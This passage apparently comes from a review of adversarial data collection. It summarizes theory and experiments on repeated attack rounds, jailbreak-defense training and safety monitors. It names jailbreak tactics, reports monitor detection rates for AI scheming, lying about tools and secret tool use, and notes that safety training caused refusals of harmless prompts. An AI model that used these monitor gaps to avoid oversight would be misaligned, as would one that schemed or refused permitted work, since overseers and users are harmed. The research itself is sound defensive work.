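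The other version gives every possible input a weight that depends on how badly the current combination handles it. The error after t rounds is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2). At ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.7% after 10 rounds, 0.03% after 20 and 0.0005% after 30, far below the floor of the simple design. But developers must sum over all possible inputs to compute the weights, and they must be able to draw samples from the target distribution. Paid writers who look for failures one at a time don't give them that sum or those samples.

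### What happened in simulations

Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on two existing datasets to test whether the floor appears outside contrived examples. One was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small color images in ten categories. They trained a small neural network that reached 73% accuracy on it, then kept only the images the network classified correctly, so that a network of the same design could get all the remaining images right. They then trained a series of new networks, each time giving more weight to images that earlier ones had misclassified, and recorded the error of the networks' majority vote.

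Over 100 repetitions with different random starting points, the vote's error leveled off above zero on average. Runs that were doing well or poorly tended to continue that way. In fifty runs on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, the error also leveled off above zero, with larger swings from round to round.

They also checked whether the poor runs resembled the example in the proof, where the vote also makes the mistakes that classifiers share. They scored each run by how closely its early rounds fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the score at round 4 had a 0.46 correlation with the vote's error at round 25, while the vote's error at round 4 barely predicted it. On SNLI, the score at round 6 had a 0.68 correlation with the final error. Shared mistakes seem to be part of why progress stops, though the CIFAR-10 correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

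In these simulations, a program reweighted a fixed set of examples, so no person could invent a new kind of failure or notice an old one coming back. The networks were tiny, with about 40,000 adjustable parameters for images and 120,000 for sentences. The simulations show that the floor can appear without a contrived dataset, but they are weak evidence about how a large pretrained model would behave after many rounds of fresh attacks.

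### How far the floor applies

The lower bound shows that a bad sequence of classifiers can exist in the worst case, but it does not rule out a sequence whose error goes to zero. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says only that progress "can stall after a few iterations". In the twenty-round study, later rounds still improved the model, though its performance on validation data had begun to level off by the end.

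The most questionable assumption is that ε stays fixed. The theory works with whole distributions and ignores sample size, so a thousand new examples have the same effect as a million. In practice, developers also switch to larger models and train them for longer. If these changes reduce ε from 0.05 to 0.01, the floor falls from 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 80,000. The theory therefore applies better to repeating the loop with the same kind of model than to a long program in which the models improve too.

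The theory also measures error as an average over a fixed distribution, which is a poor guide to safety under attack. A failure on 1 in 3,200 ordinary inputs might be acceptable in a spam filter, but if the same failure lets someone jailbreak a chatbot, an attacker can use it every time. An attack that never occurs in the target distribution does not count towards the error, so even an average error of zero would not establish broad robustness. Shirali and colleagues leave robustness to later work.

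The theory assumes annotators who are much better than real ones. They miss no errors, and in the main theorems they never mislabel anything. Progress can stop even with these annotators, which strengthens the negative result.

The theory assumes that annotators return x only as often as it occurs among the mistakes, even if every classifier so far has failed on it. But a real attacker who noticed the same failure in round after round could write hundreds of variations on it, and developers could give those variations extra weight. Whether attackers do this depends on what they can see and what earns them a bonus.

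## Experiments with human writers, from one round to twenty

Three experiments with paid writers, which ran for one, three and twenty rounds, give the most direct evidence of what repeated rounds achieve. In all three, training on adversarial data generally made models better at handling further adversarial data. Results on other tests were mixed and depended on how much data the writers produced and how closely the test resembled the passages they wrote about.

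### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Writers working for Nie and colleagues tried to fool BERT in the first round. In the second and third, they tried to fool RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design. Each attempt in those rounds went to a randomly chosen version of RoBERTa, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of any single version. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

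The fooling rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was 8.6% in the third (6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone). Overall, fewer than one sentence in ten was a confirmed success, so most of the training data is failed attacks.

Because the model changed as well as the data, a more informative measure is how much the data from one round helped with the next. Each round's test set contains only confirmed examples that fooled that round's model. The table shows BERT's accuracy on each test set, in percent, as the researchers added rounds to its training data. Guessing would score about 33%.

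| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Standard data and round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Standard data and rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Standard data and rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Training on the round 1 data raised BERT's accuracy by 44 points on the round 1 test, but by less than 4 on the round 2 test and half a point on the round 3 test. Adding the round 2 data raised it by about 13 more points on the round 2 test and 4 more on the round 3 test. BERT made a large gain on each test only after training on examples from the same round, as the patching reading would predict.

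The table probably understates how far the repairs carried over, because the round 2 and round 3 tests contain only sentences that fooled a RoBERTa model already trained on the earlier rounds. If the earlier data had fixed an entire type of failure in RoBERTa, that type would be missing from the later tests, and the benefit wouldn't appear in the results.

Over these three rounds, BERT retained its earlier skills well. Adding the round 3 data left BERT's accuracy on the round 1 test unchanged and improved it on the round 2 test. Over all three rounds, its accuracy on ordinary data fell only slightly, by 0.4 points on SNLI and about one point on MNLI.

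Nie and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came simply from having more data. They replaced part of RoBERTa's standard training set with the same number of adversarial examples. Accuracy on held-out examples from the three rounds rose from 45% to 73%, from 26% to 43% and from 27% to 42%, while accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by no more than half a point.

### Which weaknesses the three rounds repaired

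Other researchers had already built "stress tests", each aimed at one known weakness of NLI models, and these give a rough picture of what the adversarial data fixed. When Nie and colleagues added their data, RoBERTa's score rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. It barely changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and misleading word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%).

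The large gain was on the kind of example the writers had concentrated on. The researchers sorted 500 examples from each round by the kind of reasoning involved. Numbers and quantities figured in 38% of the examples in round 1, 32% in round 2 and 10% in round 3, by which time writers were relying more on word meanings and wordplay. The writers moved on to new kinds of failure, and the repairs were mostly limited to failures similar to those they had tried.

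Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, without the passages. It scored 46.3% on the round 2 test and 42.8% on the round 3 test, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the version given both. Including the passages added less than three points on each test. Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests were extremely hard for the models of the time. But the scores also suggest that part of the improvement came from habits in the writers' sentences, a problem that adversarial collection was supposed to reduce.

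The weak transfer between rounds may also reflect how little BERT learned from the examples it had. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained BERT on the round 1 attacks, then trained a text generator to imitate those attacks and added its output to BERT's training data. The generator recombined phrases from real attacks into new sentences. Although BERT had seen no examples from rounds 2 or 3, its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 43.4% on round 2 and from 29.4% to 40.2% on round 3. The generator was no better at the task than BERT, so the gain did not come from a more capable model's knowledge.

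That is a much larger transfer than the human examples produced alone. But the new scores are close to those of the model that saw only hypotheses, so the imitations may have taught BERT these writers' phrasing habits. Nobody attacked the improved model afterwards. The same approach helped much less on a later round of a hate-speech dataset, raising the score from 0.77 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

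### Where current models stand on Adversarial NLI

Language models have since improved a great deal on these tests without further rounds. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested recent models with a short instruction and no worked examples. Averaged over the three rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71.4% and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 75.2%. Grok 4.7 from xAI, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.9% on a smaller sample. By comparison, the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on all three rounds scored 56.1%.

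General progress in language models has raised scores on this benchmark well beyond what three rounds of targeted repair achieved. The comparison is imperfect, because the newer models may have been trained on similar tasks.

The round 3 test remains the hardest. In late 2024, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues) found that none of six models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters, scored above 70% on round 3 examples. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six smaller open models with many different prompts. The models' best scores ranged from about 50 to 67 in F1 averaged over the three labels. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they do not show how much of the benchmark is still unsolved.

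A perfect score may not be possible. Madaan and colleagues found some ambiguity in all 40 of the large Meta model's MNLI errors that they examined. They did not repeat this analysis for Adversarial NLI, whose creators judged 3 to 4% of the examples they analyzed to be ambiguous or debatable.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found lasting evidence that the attackers wrote better data. They deleted every noun from the test items, which should make most unanswerable. Models that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI and only 14 to 29% on Adversarial NLI. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 54% on MNLI and 42 to 43% on the three adversarial rounds. Writing against a model removed many shortcuts, but some remained.

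### A randomized comparison over one round

Adversarial NLI had no comparison group writing about the same passages without a model. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) included one and randomly assigned writers to groups. The task was question answering, in which a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question.

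In all, 741 people wrote questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool the slightly more accurate ELECTRA, and a third wrote without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and writers earned 75 cents for every five questions they wrote about a passage. Those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

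Comparing the groups' complete output would not have been fair, because some passages are easier to write tricky questions about than others. The researchers therefore matched the training sets passage by passage. Suppose that two of the five adversarial questions about a passage fooled BERT. That passage then contributed two questions to each of three training sets:

- the two questions that fooled BERT
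- two questions picked at random from the five that the adversarial writers wrote, whether or not they fooled it
- two questions picked at random from those written without a model

The researchers excluded passages on which BERT made no mistakes. Each of the three sets had about 11,300 training questions on the same passages in the same proportions, so neither the number of questions nor their subject matter could explain a difference in results. The researchers built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA. They then fine-tuned BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on each set ten times to average out chance variation.

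The adversarial questions helped on three other adversarial tests, taken from an earlier project in which people had attacked three question-answering models. The measure was exact match, the share of answers that agree with the reference answer word for word. Compared with training on standard questions, training on the questions that fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's exact match from 12.8% to 21.9% on the hardest test, from 20.0% to 30.2% on the next and from 40.0% to 46.3% on the easiest. But ELECTRA did no better on these tests when trained on questions written against ELECTRA than when trained on standard questions.

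Training on adversarial data usually led to lower scores on ordinary questions from other sources than training on standard data did. Twelve datasets were used, covering biomedical research, news, trivia, school textbooks and other material. BERT did significantly better after standard training on nine of them, and by more than ten points on six of those nine. On the biomedical questions, for example, it scored 35.1% after standard training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

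The DROP dataset was often an exception. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 24.4% after standard training. DROP is itself an adversarial dataset, and many of its questions involve arithmetic or counting. The questions that fooled BERT also involved numbers more often than standard questions did, so this gain again appeared on the kind of question the attackers had concentrated on.

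Mixing adversarial and ordinary data, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, reduced the harm but did not always remove it. RoBERTa scored 47.5% on a trivia dataset after training on 23,100 ordinary questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the score to 38.8%. Adding the random adversarial questions instead gave 46.7%, and adding standard questions gave 48.0%.

### Why the successful attacks made worse training data

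As in the trivia example, models trained on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions usually did better than models trained on only the questions that had fooled the model the writers were trying to fool. This was true on the ordinary datasets and, in most cases, on the older adversarial tests. The result is consistent with Bowman and Dahl's objection to keeping only a model's errors.

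The wording of the questions shows how this happened. In equal samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the standard writers' questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 in the sample of successful attacks. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good with dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. Keeping only the successful questions then removed many of the remaining date questions.

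Wrong labels may also have contributed. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong reference answer usually counts as having fooled the model. A training set made only of successful attacks is therefore likely to contain more of these mistakes than a random sample.

The study cannot show what would have happened in later rounds, because nobody retrained the model while writers were attacking it. If developers had retrained BERT on the successful questions and it had become worse at dates, writers in the next round could have earned bonuses by asking about dates. The data might then have become more balanced over time. Wallace and colleagues ran many rounds partly to find out whether the harm would disappear.

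### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues could not run a large project for years, so they made the task small enough for a model to improve quickly. All the writing in their experiment was about the same ten passages, including an explanation of sound, an account of yellow fever experiments, a life of Faraday, and a story about a boy fitting wires into a board. They also reduced the three NLI labels to two, entailed or not, because people often disagree about whether a sentence is neutral or a contradiction.

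The researchers ran three groups of writers side by side for twenty rounds. One group wrote without a model. Another attacked a fixed model, a RoBERTa model already trained on SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset. The third group began with that model, but the researchers retrained it on the group's sentences after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, and nobody worked in more than one group. All three groups worked at the same times of day, so that differences in who was online would affect them equally.

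Comparison with the fixed-model group separates the effect of updating a model from the effect of attacking it. Writers fooled the fixed model about as often at the end as at the beginning, while the updated model became harder to fool. This is probably because retraining improved the updated model, not because writers in general got worse at fooling models.

For the main test, the researchers wanted new sentences that nobody had designed to defeat a particular model. Three of the researchers wrote 680, and five others who had published on NLI or on misleading patterns in data wrote another 320. None of them used a model while writing. Fifteen crowd workers then labeled each sentence, and the researchers removed the 21 on which nine or fewer had chosen the intended label. Human accuracy, estimated from five more labels per sentence, was 93.2%.

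After each round, the researchers trained a new model for each group on all of that group's data so far, always starting from the same RoBERTa model. They repeated the training five times. The standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds. It then lost its lead because accuracy with standard data soon flattened, while accuracy with adversarial data kept rising.

By round 20, the model trained on data written against the updated model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the standard-data model scored about 79%. The difference, roughly 54 of the 979 test sentences, is statistically significant. The model trained on fixed-model data scored between the two and differed significantly from both.

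The early rounds match the one-round study, in which standard data did better on non-adversarial tests. But the number of rounds cannot fully explain the later reversal, because the fixed-model group also attacked a model that never changed, and its data still overtook the standard data once there was enough of it. The choice of test may be an important difference between the studies. Wallace and colleagues tested models on new sentences about the same ten passages, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested them on questions from twelve other datasets.

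Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as a standard one, because people took longer to write and check it. A budget for twenty rounds of standard collection would therefore pay for about ten rounds of DADC. Wallace and colleagues still consider DADC the better value, since additional standard data soon stopped helping. A project that could pay for only a few rounds would have done better with standard collection.

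The results of both tests call for some caution. Most of the main test's sentences came from people running the study, who may have favored the more complex sentences that adversarial writers also tend to produce. The researchers found the same ranking on a second test, made of sentences held back from all three groups, but two of those groups had been attacking a model.

### Whether the data suited only the model it was written against

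Examples written to fool one model may reflect that model's peculiarities. To check this, Wallace and colleagues used the data to train ALBERT, a newer model that no writer had attacked. Its score on the expert test was 69.1% before this training. The standard data raised the score to 83.1%, the fixed-model data to 84.6% and the updated-model data to 85.8%.

Part of the benefit therefore carried over to ALBERT. Compared with standard data, the updated-model data reduced ALBERT's errors by 16% and RoBERTa's by 26%. Some of RoBERTa's gain probably came from fixing weaknesses that ALBERT did not share. Nie and colleagues found a related effect when they trained RoBERTa and BERT on all their data. RoBERTa was usually stronger, but it did no better than BERT on the tests from rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa had been the target.

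Developers who often replace their models want old attack data to remain useful, and the ALBERT result suggests that it does. However, ALBERT was similar to RoBERTa and had first trained on the same NLI datasets, so the experiment did not test a very different successor.

### What changed in the sentences

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know why the adversarial data worked better in the end, so they compared the sentences from the three groups. They cut each dataset to 6,911 sentences, the number that the updated-model group had left after the label checks. The results included these:

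| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighboring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Label accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of high-overlap sentences that are entailed | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

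The last row concerns the word-overlap shortcut and covers sentences in which more than 90% of the words also appear in the passage.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the dynamic data is more diverse, more complex and less affected by shortcuts. The evidence is clearest for complexity. Grammatical complexity rose from round to round in the updated-model group and stayed roughly level in the other two, so updating the model seems to have led writers to produce more complex sentences.

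The vocabulary figures are weaker evidence. Sentences in the updated-model group were about 20% longer, and longer texts contain more distinct words even when they are no more varied. The group used only about 8% more distinct words and 10% more word pairs, which the extra length alone could explain. The lower similarity between sentences is better evidence of variety, but the difference is small.

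The difference in hypothesis-only accuracy also shrinks after adjusting for how common each label was. The more common label applied to 58.5% of sentences in the standard data and 54.6% in the updated-model data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis therefore beat the best constant guess by about 17 points on the standard data and about 15 on the updated-model data. The same adjustment makes the improvement in the overlap figures look larger. High-overlap sentences were entailed about 13 points more often than average in the standard data, but only about 2 points more often in the updated-model data.

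These measures show that writers produced harder and somewhat more varied sentences, but they don't directly measure coverage. A set of complex sentences could still miss entire types of failure.

### What the twenty rounds did not achieve

The clearest negative result was that twenty rounds of adversarial data collection and retraining brought no measurable gain beyond the ten passages. Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on HANS and on the part of the MNLI test set that uses kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data. The models from all three groups scored about the same as one another and as the model they had started from.

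The HANS result is especially informative because the updated-model data contained much less of the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that training on HANS-like sentences can largely fix this weakness, but reducing the shortcut in sentences about ten passages evidently was not enough.

DADC might still improve performance on new passages under other conditions. The starting model had trained on more than 900,000 examples, and about 7,000 more on ten passages may have been too few to change its general behavior. The standard data brought no gain on these tests either. The experiment did not test whether the same effort spread over many more passages would help.

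Wallace and colleagues treat the ten passages as a small-scale model of the whole task, and expect that if DADC covers the difficult phenomena there, it could do so elsewhere with enough data. They kept about 690 sentences per passage, while Adversarial NLI has about 16 for each of its 10,776 passages. Collecting 690 for each of those passages would take more than seven million checked sentences, and the passages would still be a small sample of written English. A larger project might need fewer sentences per passage, because what a model learns from one passage could help it with another, but the HANS and MNLI results show no sign of this.

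The small scale also favored DADC. With only ten passages, there were fewer failures to find, and each passage received 55 attempts per round. The final model still made more than twice as many errors as people did, even on sentences about passages it had seen hundreds of times in training. The researchers stopped at round 20 because the model's accuracy on validation data, the sentences held back to monitor training, had begun to level off. They did not show that another twenty rounds would have closed the gap with people.

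The study provides little evidence about deliberate attacks on the finished model, because the expert test was hard but not adversarial and there was no held-out attack. The study's main result is better performance on new, non-adversarial sentences about familiar passages, which is only a small part of broad robustness.

### Why the later gains do not contradict the stall theorem

Shirali and colleagues proved that the guarantee for repeated rounds may stop improving after three rounds, yet in the twenty-round study adversarial data overtook standard data only after the fourth. The two results are compatible because the theorem shows that some sequences of models can stop improving, while others may continue to improve.

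The error rates in the experiment were also far above the theoretical floor of ε²/8, where ε is the largest share of its training data that a model may get wrong. Even if ε were as high as 15.6%, the final model's error rate on the expert test, the floor would be about 0.3%, roughly a fiftieth of that error rate. A smaller ε would make the floor even lower. The three-round guarantee doesn't help here either, because it is useful only when ε is below about 9%.

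A round in the theory also differs from a round in the experiment. The theory assumes that annotators return every mistake the model makes, in unlimited quantity. Wallace and colleagues collected 550 sentences per round, and the model handled many of them correctly. Writers in round 10 could therefore still have been finding mistakes that ideal annotators would have reported in round 1. All twenty rounds together may have exposed fewer of the model's mistakes than three theoretical rounds would.

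Part of the later improvement probably came from having more examples, which the theory doesn't account for. The clearest evidence is the fixed-model data, which overtook the standard data even though the model was never updated. The theory's main results also concern a majority vote among all the models trained so far, whereas the experiment measured each round's model individually, trained on the data up to that round.

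The flattening near round 20 does not confirm the theorem, which concerns one particular cause of flattening, forgetting. Learning curves usually flatten as data accumulates, and the curve for standard data flattened sooner, with no attackers involved. To find out whether forgetting occurred, researchers would have to track individual mistakes from round to round and see whether corrected ones came back.

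### Later studies with human writers

No later study seems to have repeated the twenty-round experiment or run a similar one with human writers for as long. Wallace and colleagues called for similar experiments on other tasks and with more passages. One well-known campaign on English hate speech ran for four rounds, according to *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), which describes a German hate-speech dataset. Some later researchers have tried to make each round more productive, for example by suggesting attacks to the writers.

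The best evidence for long campaigns with human writers still comes from one experiment, on one task in one language, with models now several generations old. Today's models make fewer simple mistakes, so writers may need more time to find each new failure, but the failures they find may be more informative. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

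## Experiments on the variety of attacks and attackers in the training data

Collecting more kinds of attack can expose new failures, as can running more rounds. But a more varied collection is usually larger too, so a model trained on it may improve just because there is more data. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether variety itself helps. Variety made little difference to how well language models resisted attacks in two of the studies, and a large difference in a third. In the fourth, a study of safety monitors, it helped with some kinds of failure but not others.

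### How to measure the effect of variety

The simplest design fixes the number of training examples and varies the number of attack styles they come from. With 1,200 examples, for instance, one model could train on a single style and another on 100 examples of each of twelve styles. The varied set has fewer examples of each style, so it makes the model more robust than the single-style set does only if the model learns something from the mixture that makes up for this.

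The test should use held-out attacks, because a varied training set is more likely to contain whatever style the researchers test. One way is to train on every source except one and test on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this for detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. Even after training on many datasets, the detectors scored 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on a new one than on test prompts from the datasets they were trained on, on a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100. One reason was that the detectors relied partly on traces of the dataset each prompt came from. A classifier could identify that dataset 96.6% of the time.

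### Little difference from more styles of attack

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected 2,949 harmful requests and applied 20 jailbreak styles to them, such as putting the request in the past tense. They trained four open models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using a method that makes the safe answer more likely. The training data covered 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 styles. The test used nine other styles and different harmful topics.

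Training on more styles sometimes reduced the share of unsafe answers, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. Varying the number of harmful topics from one to six gave a similar result. Training on the full data did make the models more robust to unfamiliar styles, cutting the share of unsafe answers by 10% to 30%. In three of the four models, most of that gain came from the first 2,000 examples.

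A small benefit from variety could have gone unnoticed, because the classifier that judged the answers agreed with human raters only 78% of the time. Training on many examples also led to unnecessary refusals. After training on nearly 4,000 examples, the largest Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small effect with far less data. Their method leaves a language model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They trained it on 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones, then tested five models on nine kinds of harmful prompt. The table shows averages for four choices of harmful training prompts.

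| Harmful training prompts | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless but alarming prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, with no jailbreak | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Jailbreaks found by an automated search | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| Five of each | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Without the defense, the models rejected about 71% of the harmful prompts. Plain requests were almost as useful as the mixture, even though they contain no attack. Raising the number of harmful prompts in the mixture from 15 to 60 increased the rejection rate to 99.1%, a bigger gain than any change in the kind of prompt produced.

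These averages leave little room for variety to help, and six of the nine test categories came from similar programs that automatically search for text that defeats a model. Attackers who adapted to the defended models did better, and models trained on plain requests rejected 85.2% of their attacks. Obidov and colleagues did not test models trained on the mixture against these adaptive attacks, so variety could still help against them.

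### A large difference from mixed tactics

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the tactics used to disguise them. One training set put every request in the past tense. Another used ReNeLLM, a published method that rewords, restructures and misspells requests. The third mixed six tactics, including these two. Wu and colleagues paired the prompts with safe answers and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. The table shows the percentage of test prompts whose answers got the highest harm score from a language model judge.

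| Test | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| AdvBench, with invented personas | 44 | 49 | 36 | 9 |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| StrongREJECT | 25 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| DAN | 49 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| JailbreakV | 45 | 28 | 24 | 19 |

The model trained on the mixed set did best on every test, with one tie. Its largest lead was on attacks with invented personas, but its training data included such attacks, so they were not held out. The model trained only on past-tense attacks had not seen persona attacks, and it failed on them slightly more often than before training.

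DAN and JailbreakV, two jailbreak collections from other researchers, are probably better tests of transfer. On these, training on ReNeLLM alone lowered the rates by more than 20 points, and training on the mixed set lowered them by another 5 or 6, so most of the gain came from training on one tactic.

Variety may not fully explain the mixed set's lead. The mixed set did better on past-tense attacks than the set made entirely of them (3% against 12%), although it contained fewer. Wu and colleagues included a disguised version of a request in the mixed set only if it got past the original model, and they describe no such filter for the single-tactic sets. The mixed set may therefore have contained more instructive examples. Such filtering does not always help, since Kaushik and colleagues found that successful attacks made worse training data than a random sample.

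Wu and colleagues also compared their mixed data with six older datasets, using 3,000 examples from each. The mixed data did best on most tests, but ATTAQ, an older dataset with less varied tactics, did slightly better on HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

### Mixed results for safety monitors

A monitor reads a chatbot's conversations and flags unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on about 85,000 conversations chosen to exclude seven kinds of failure. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A monitor built on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but only 38.8% on average across the seven excluded kinds.

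To test variety, Feng and colleagues added examples of six of the excluded kinds to the training data and tested the monitor on the seventh. An improvement might mean only that one of the six resembled the seventh. To check for this, they also trained six separate monitors, each with one extra kind, and counted the test conversations that at least one of them caught. If a single monitor trained on all six kinds catches more than the six separate monitors combined, it has probably learned something from the combination that they did not learn from any single kind. The table gives the percentage of failures caught by the Gemma 2 9B monitors.

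| Kind of failure tested | Original data | Any of six separate monitors | One monitor, all six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Using a tool without telling the user | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming (hiding a harmful plan) | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
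| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

The strongest evidence for variety comes from scheming. The combined monitor caught more of it than the separate monitors did in all six models that Feng and colleagues tried. However, the separate monitors caught more attempts to control the user in all six models, and more jailbreaks in five.

Those losses may look worse than they are. Each separate monitor could wrongly flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the combined monitor had to stay at 1%. A comparison with the original data is more direct evidence of harm. Adding the six other kinds reduced detection of controlling answers from 72.0% to 68.6% in the smallest Gemma model and from 84.7% to 81.5% in the largest.

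The experiment did not hold the number of extra conversations fixed either. The combined monitor received several times as many as any separate one, which may account for part of its success with scheming. But the additional conversations helped little with insecure code, where no monitor in the experiment caught much more than 10%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone. They also added a detector that flags anything unlike the training data, which raised the Gemma 2 9B monitor's average from 38.8% to 44.8%. At first the detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Showing it 20 harmless Swahili examples cut this to 7.6% and kept the gain.

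### Why the results differ

Similarity between training and test attacks explains part of the disagreement. Adding examples of secret tool use to the training data raised detection of lies about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, while detection of insecure code, which resembled none of the other failures, barely improved. These results fit the view that training only patches attacks similar to those in the data. The results for scheming fit it less well, because the best single addition raised detection to 57.5% and all six together raised it to 81.6%.

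The training method can matter more than the mix of training prompts. Results for the four choices of prompts differed by less than two points. With the same 30 prompts, models trained with AttentionSwitch rejected an average of 97% of harmful prompts, compared with 79% for an earlier method that also adjusts attention heads. Models given standard fine-tuning on those prompts rejected 96%, but they gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary harmless requests.

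AttentionSwitch trains a model to give refusals that it already gives to some harmful requests. If many jailbreaks work by suppressing the same refusal behavior, strengthening that behavior with plain requests could protect against all of them. This protection is probably limited, because Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different attack methods exploit different features of prompts. The defense in *Steering Beyond the Support* uses no attack examples and instead trains on simulated versions of a jailbroken model's internal activity. The monitors had a harder task, because they had to recognize failures such as insecure code that looked nothing like the unsafe conversations in their training data. Varied examples may be more valuable when a model has to learn what counts as a failure than when it only has to refuse more reliably.

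The studies also count attacks differently. Wu and colleagues treat ReNeLLM as one tactic, although it combines several changes to a prompt, so a set with only that tactic may contain more than one failure family. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues count three ReNeLLM templates as separate styles and put two in the training data and one in the test data. They also count each of seven variants of another method, FuzzLLM, as a style. A set with twelve styles may therefore contain far fewer than twelve failure families.

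### New wording and new failure families

Two prompts with almost no words in common can exploit the same weakness, while prompts that differ by only a few words can exploit different ones. Varying the wording within a failure family can help a repair work on the rest of that family, which helps with the repair condition in Majumdar and Chavan's theorem. Adding a new family helps with the theorem's discovery condition, because it gives developers a chance to repair something they had missed.

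Wu and colleagues tested the effect of varied wording, using requests without jailbreaks. They made one less varied training set by rewriting the requests in simpler words, and another by choosing requests that resembled one another. Both sets had 3,000 examples, as did the original data. Averaged over seven tests, the rate of extremely harmful answers was 27% before training, 19% after training on either less varied set, and 12% after training on the original data. Varied wording therefore seems to help, although the requests chosen for similarity may also have covered fewer subjects.

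Another experiment limited the training data to two of fourteen categories of harm. With a limited number of examples, the model did somewhat better on those two categories than a model trained on all fourteen, and worse on the others. A developer who expects one kind of attack might reasonably choose the narrow data, but it is a poor choice for broad robustness.

Categories of harm differ from failure families, however. One jailbreak may work for requests about both fraud and weapons, and a model may refuse one fraudulent request but answer another for unrelated reasons. Developers would need to know which failures a single repair fixes together, and they cannot learn this from counts of topics, tactics or distinct words. The diversity measures in the twenty-round study have the same limitation.

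### Variety among the people who attack

A group of attackers with different languages, expertise and backgrounds might find failures that a uniform group would miss, if the attackers have different blind spots. Finding those failures doesn't show that training on them makes a model more robust.

The experiments with human writers were designed to keep the groups of writers alike, so they don't settle whether attacker diversity improves robustness. That design was sensible for measuring the effect of attacking a model, but it removed the differences between people that a study of diversity would need.

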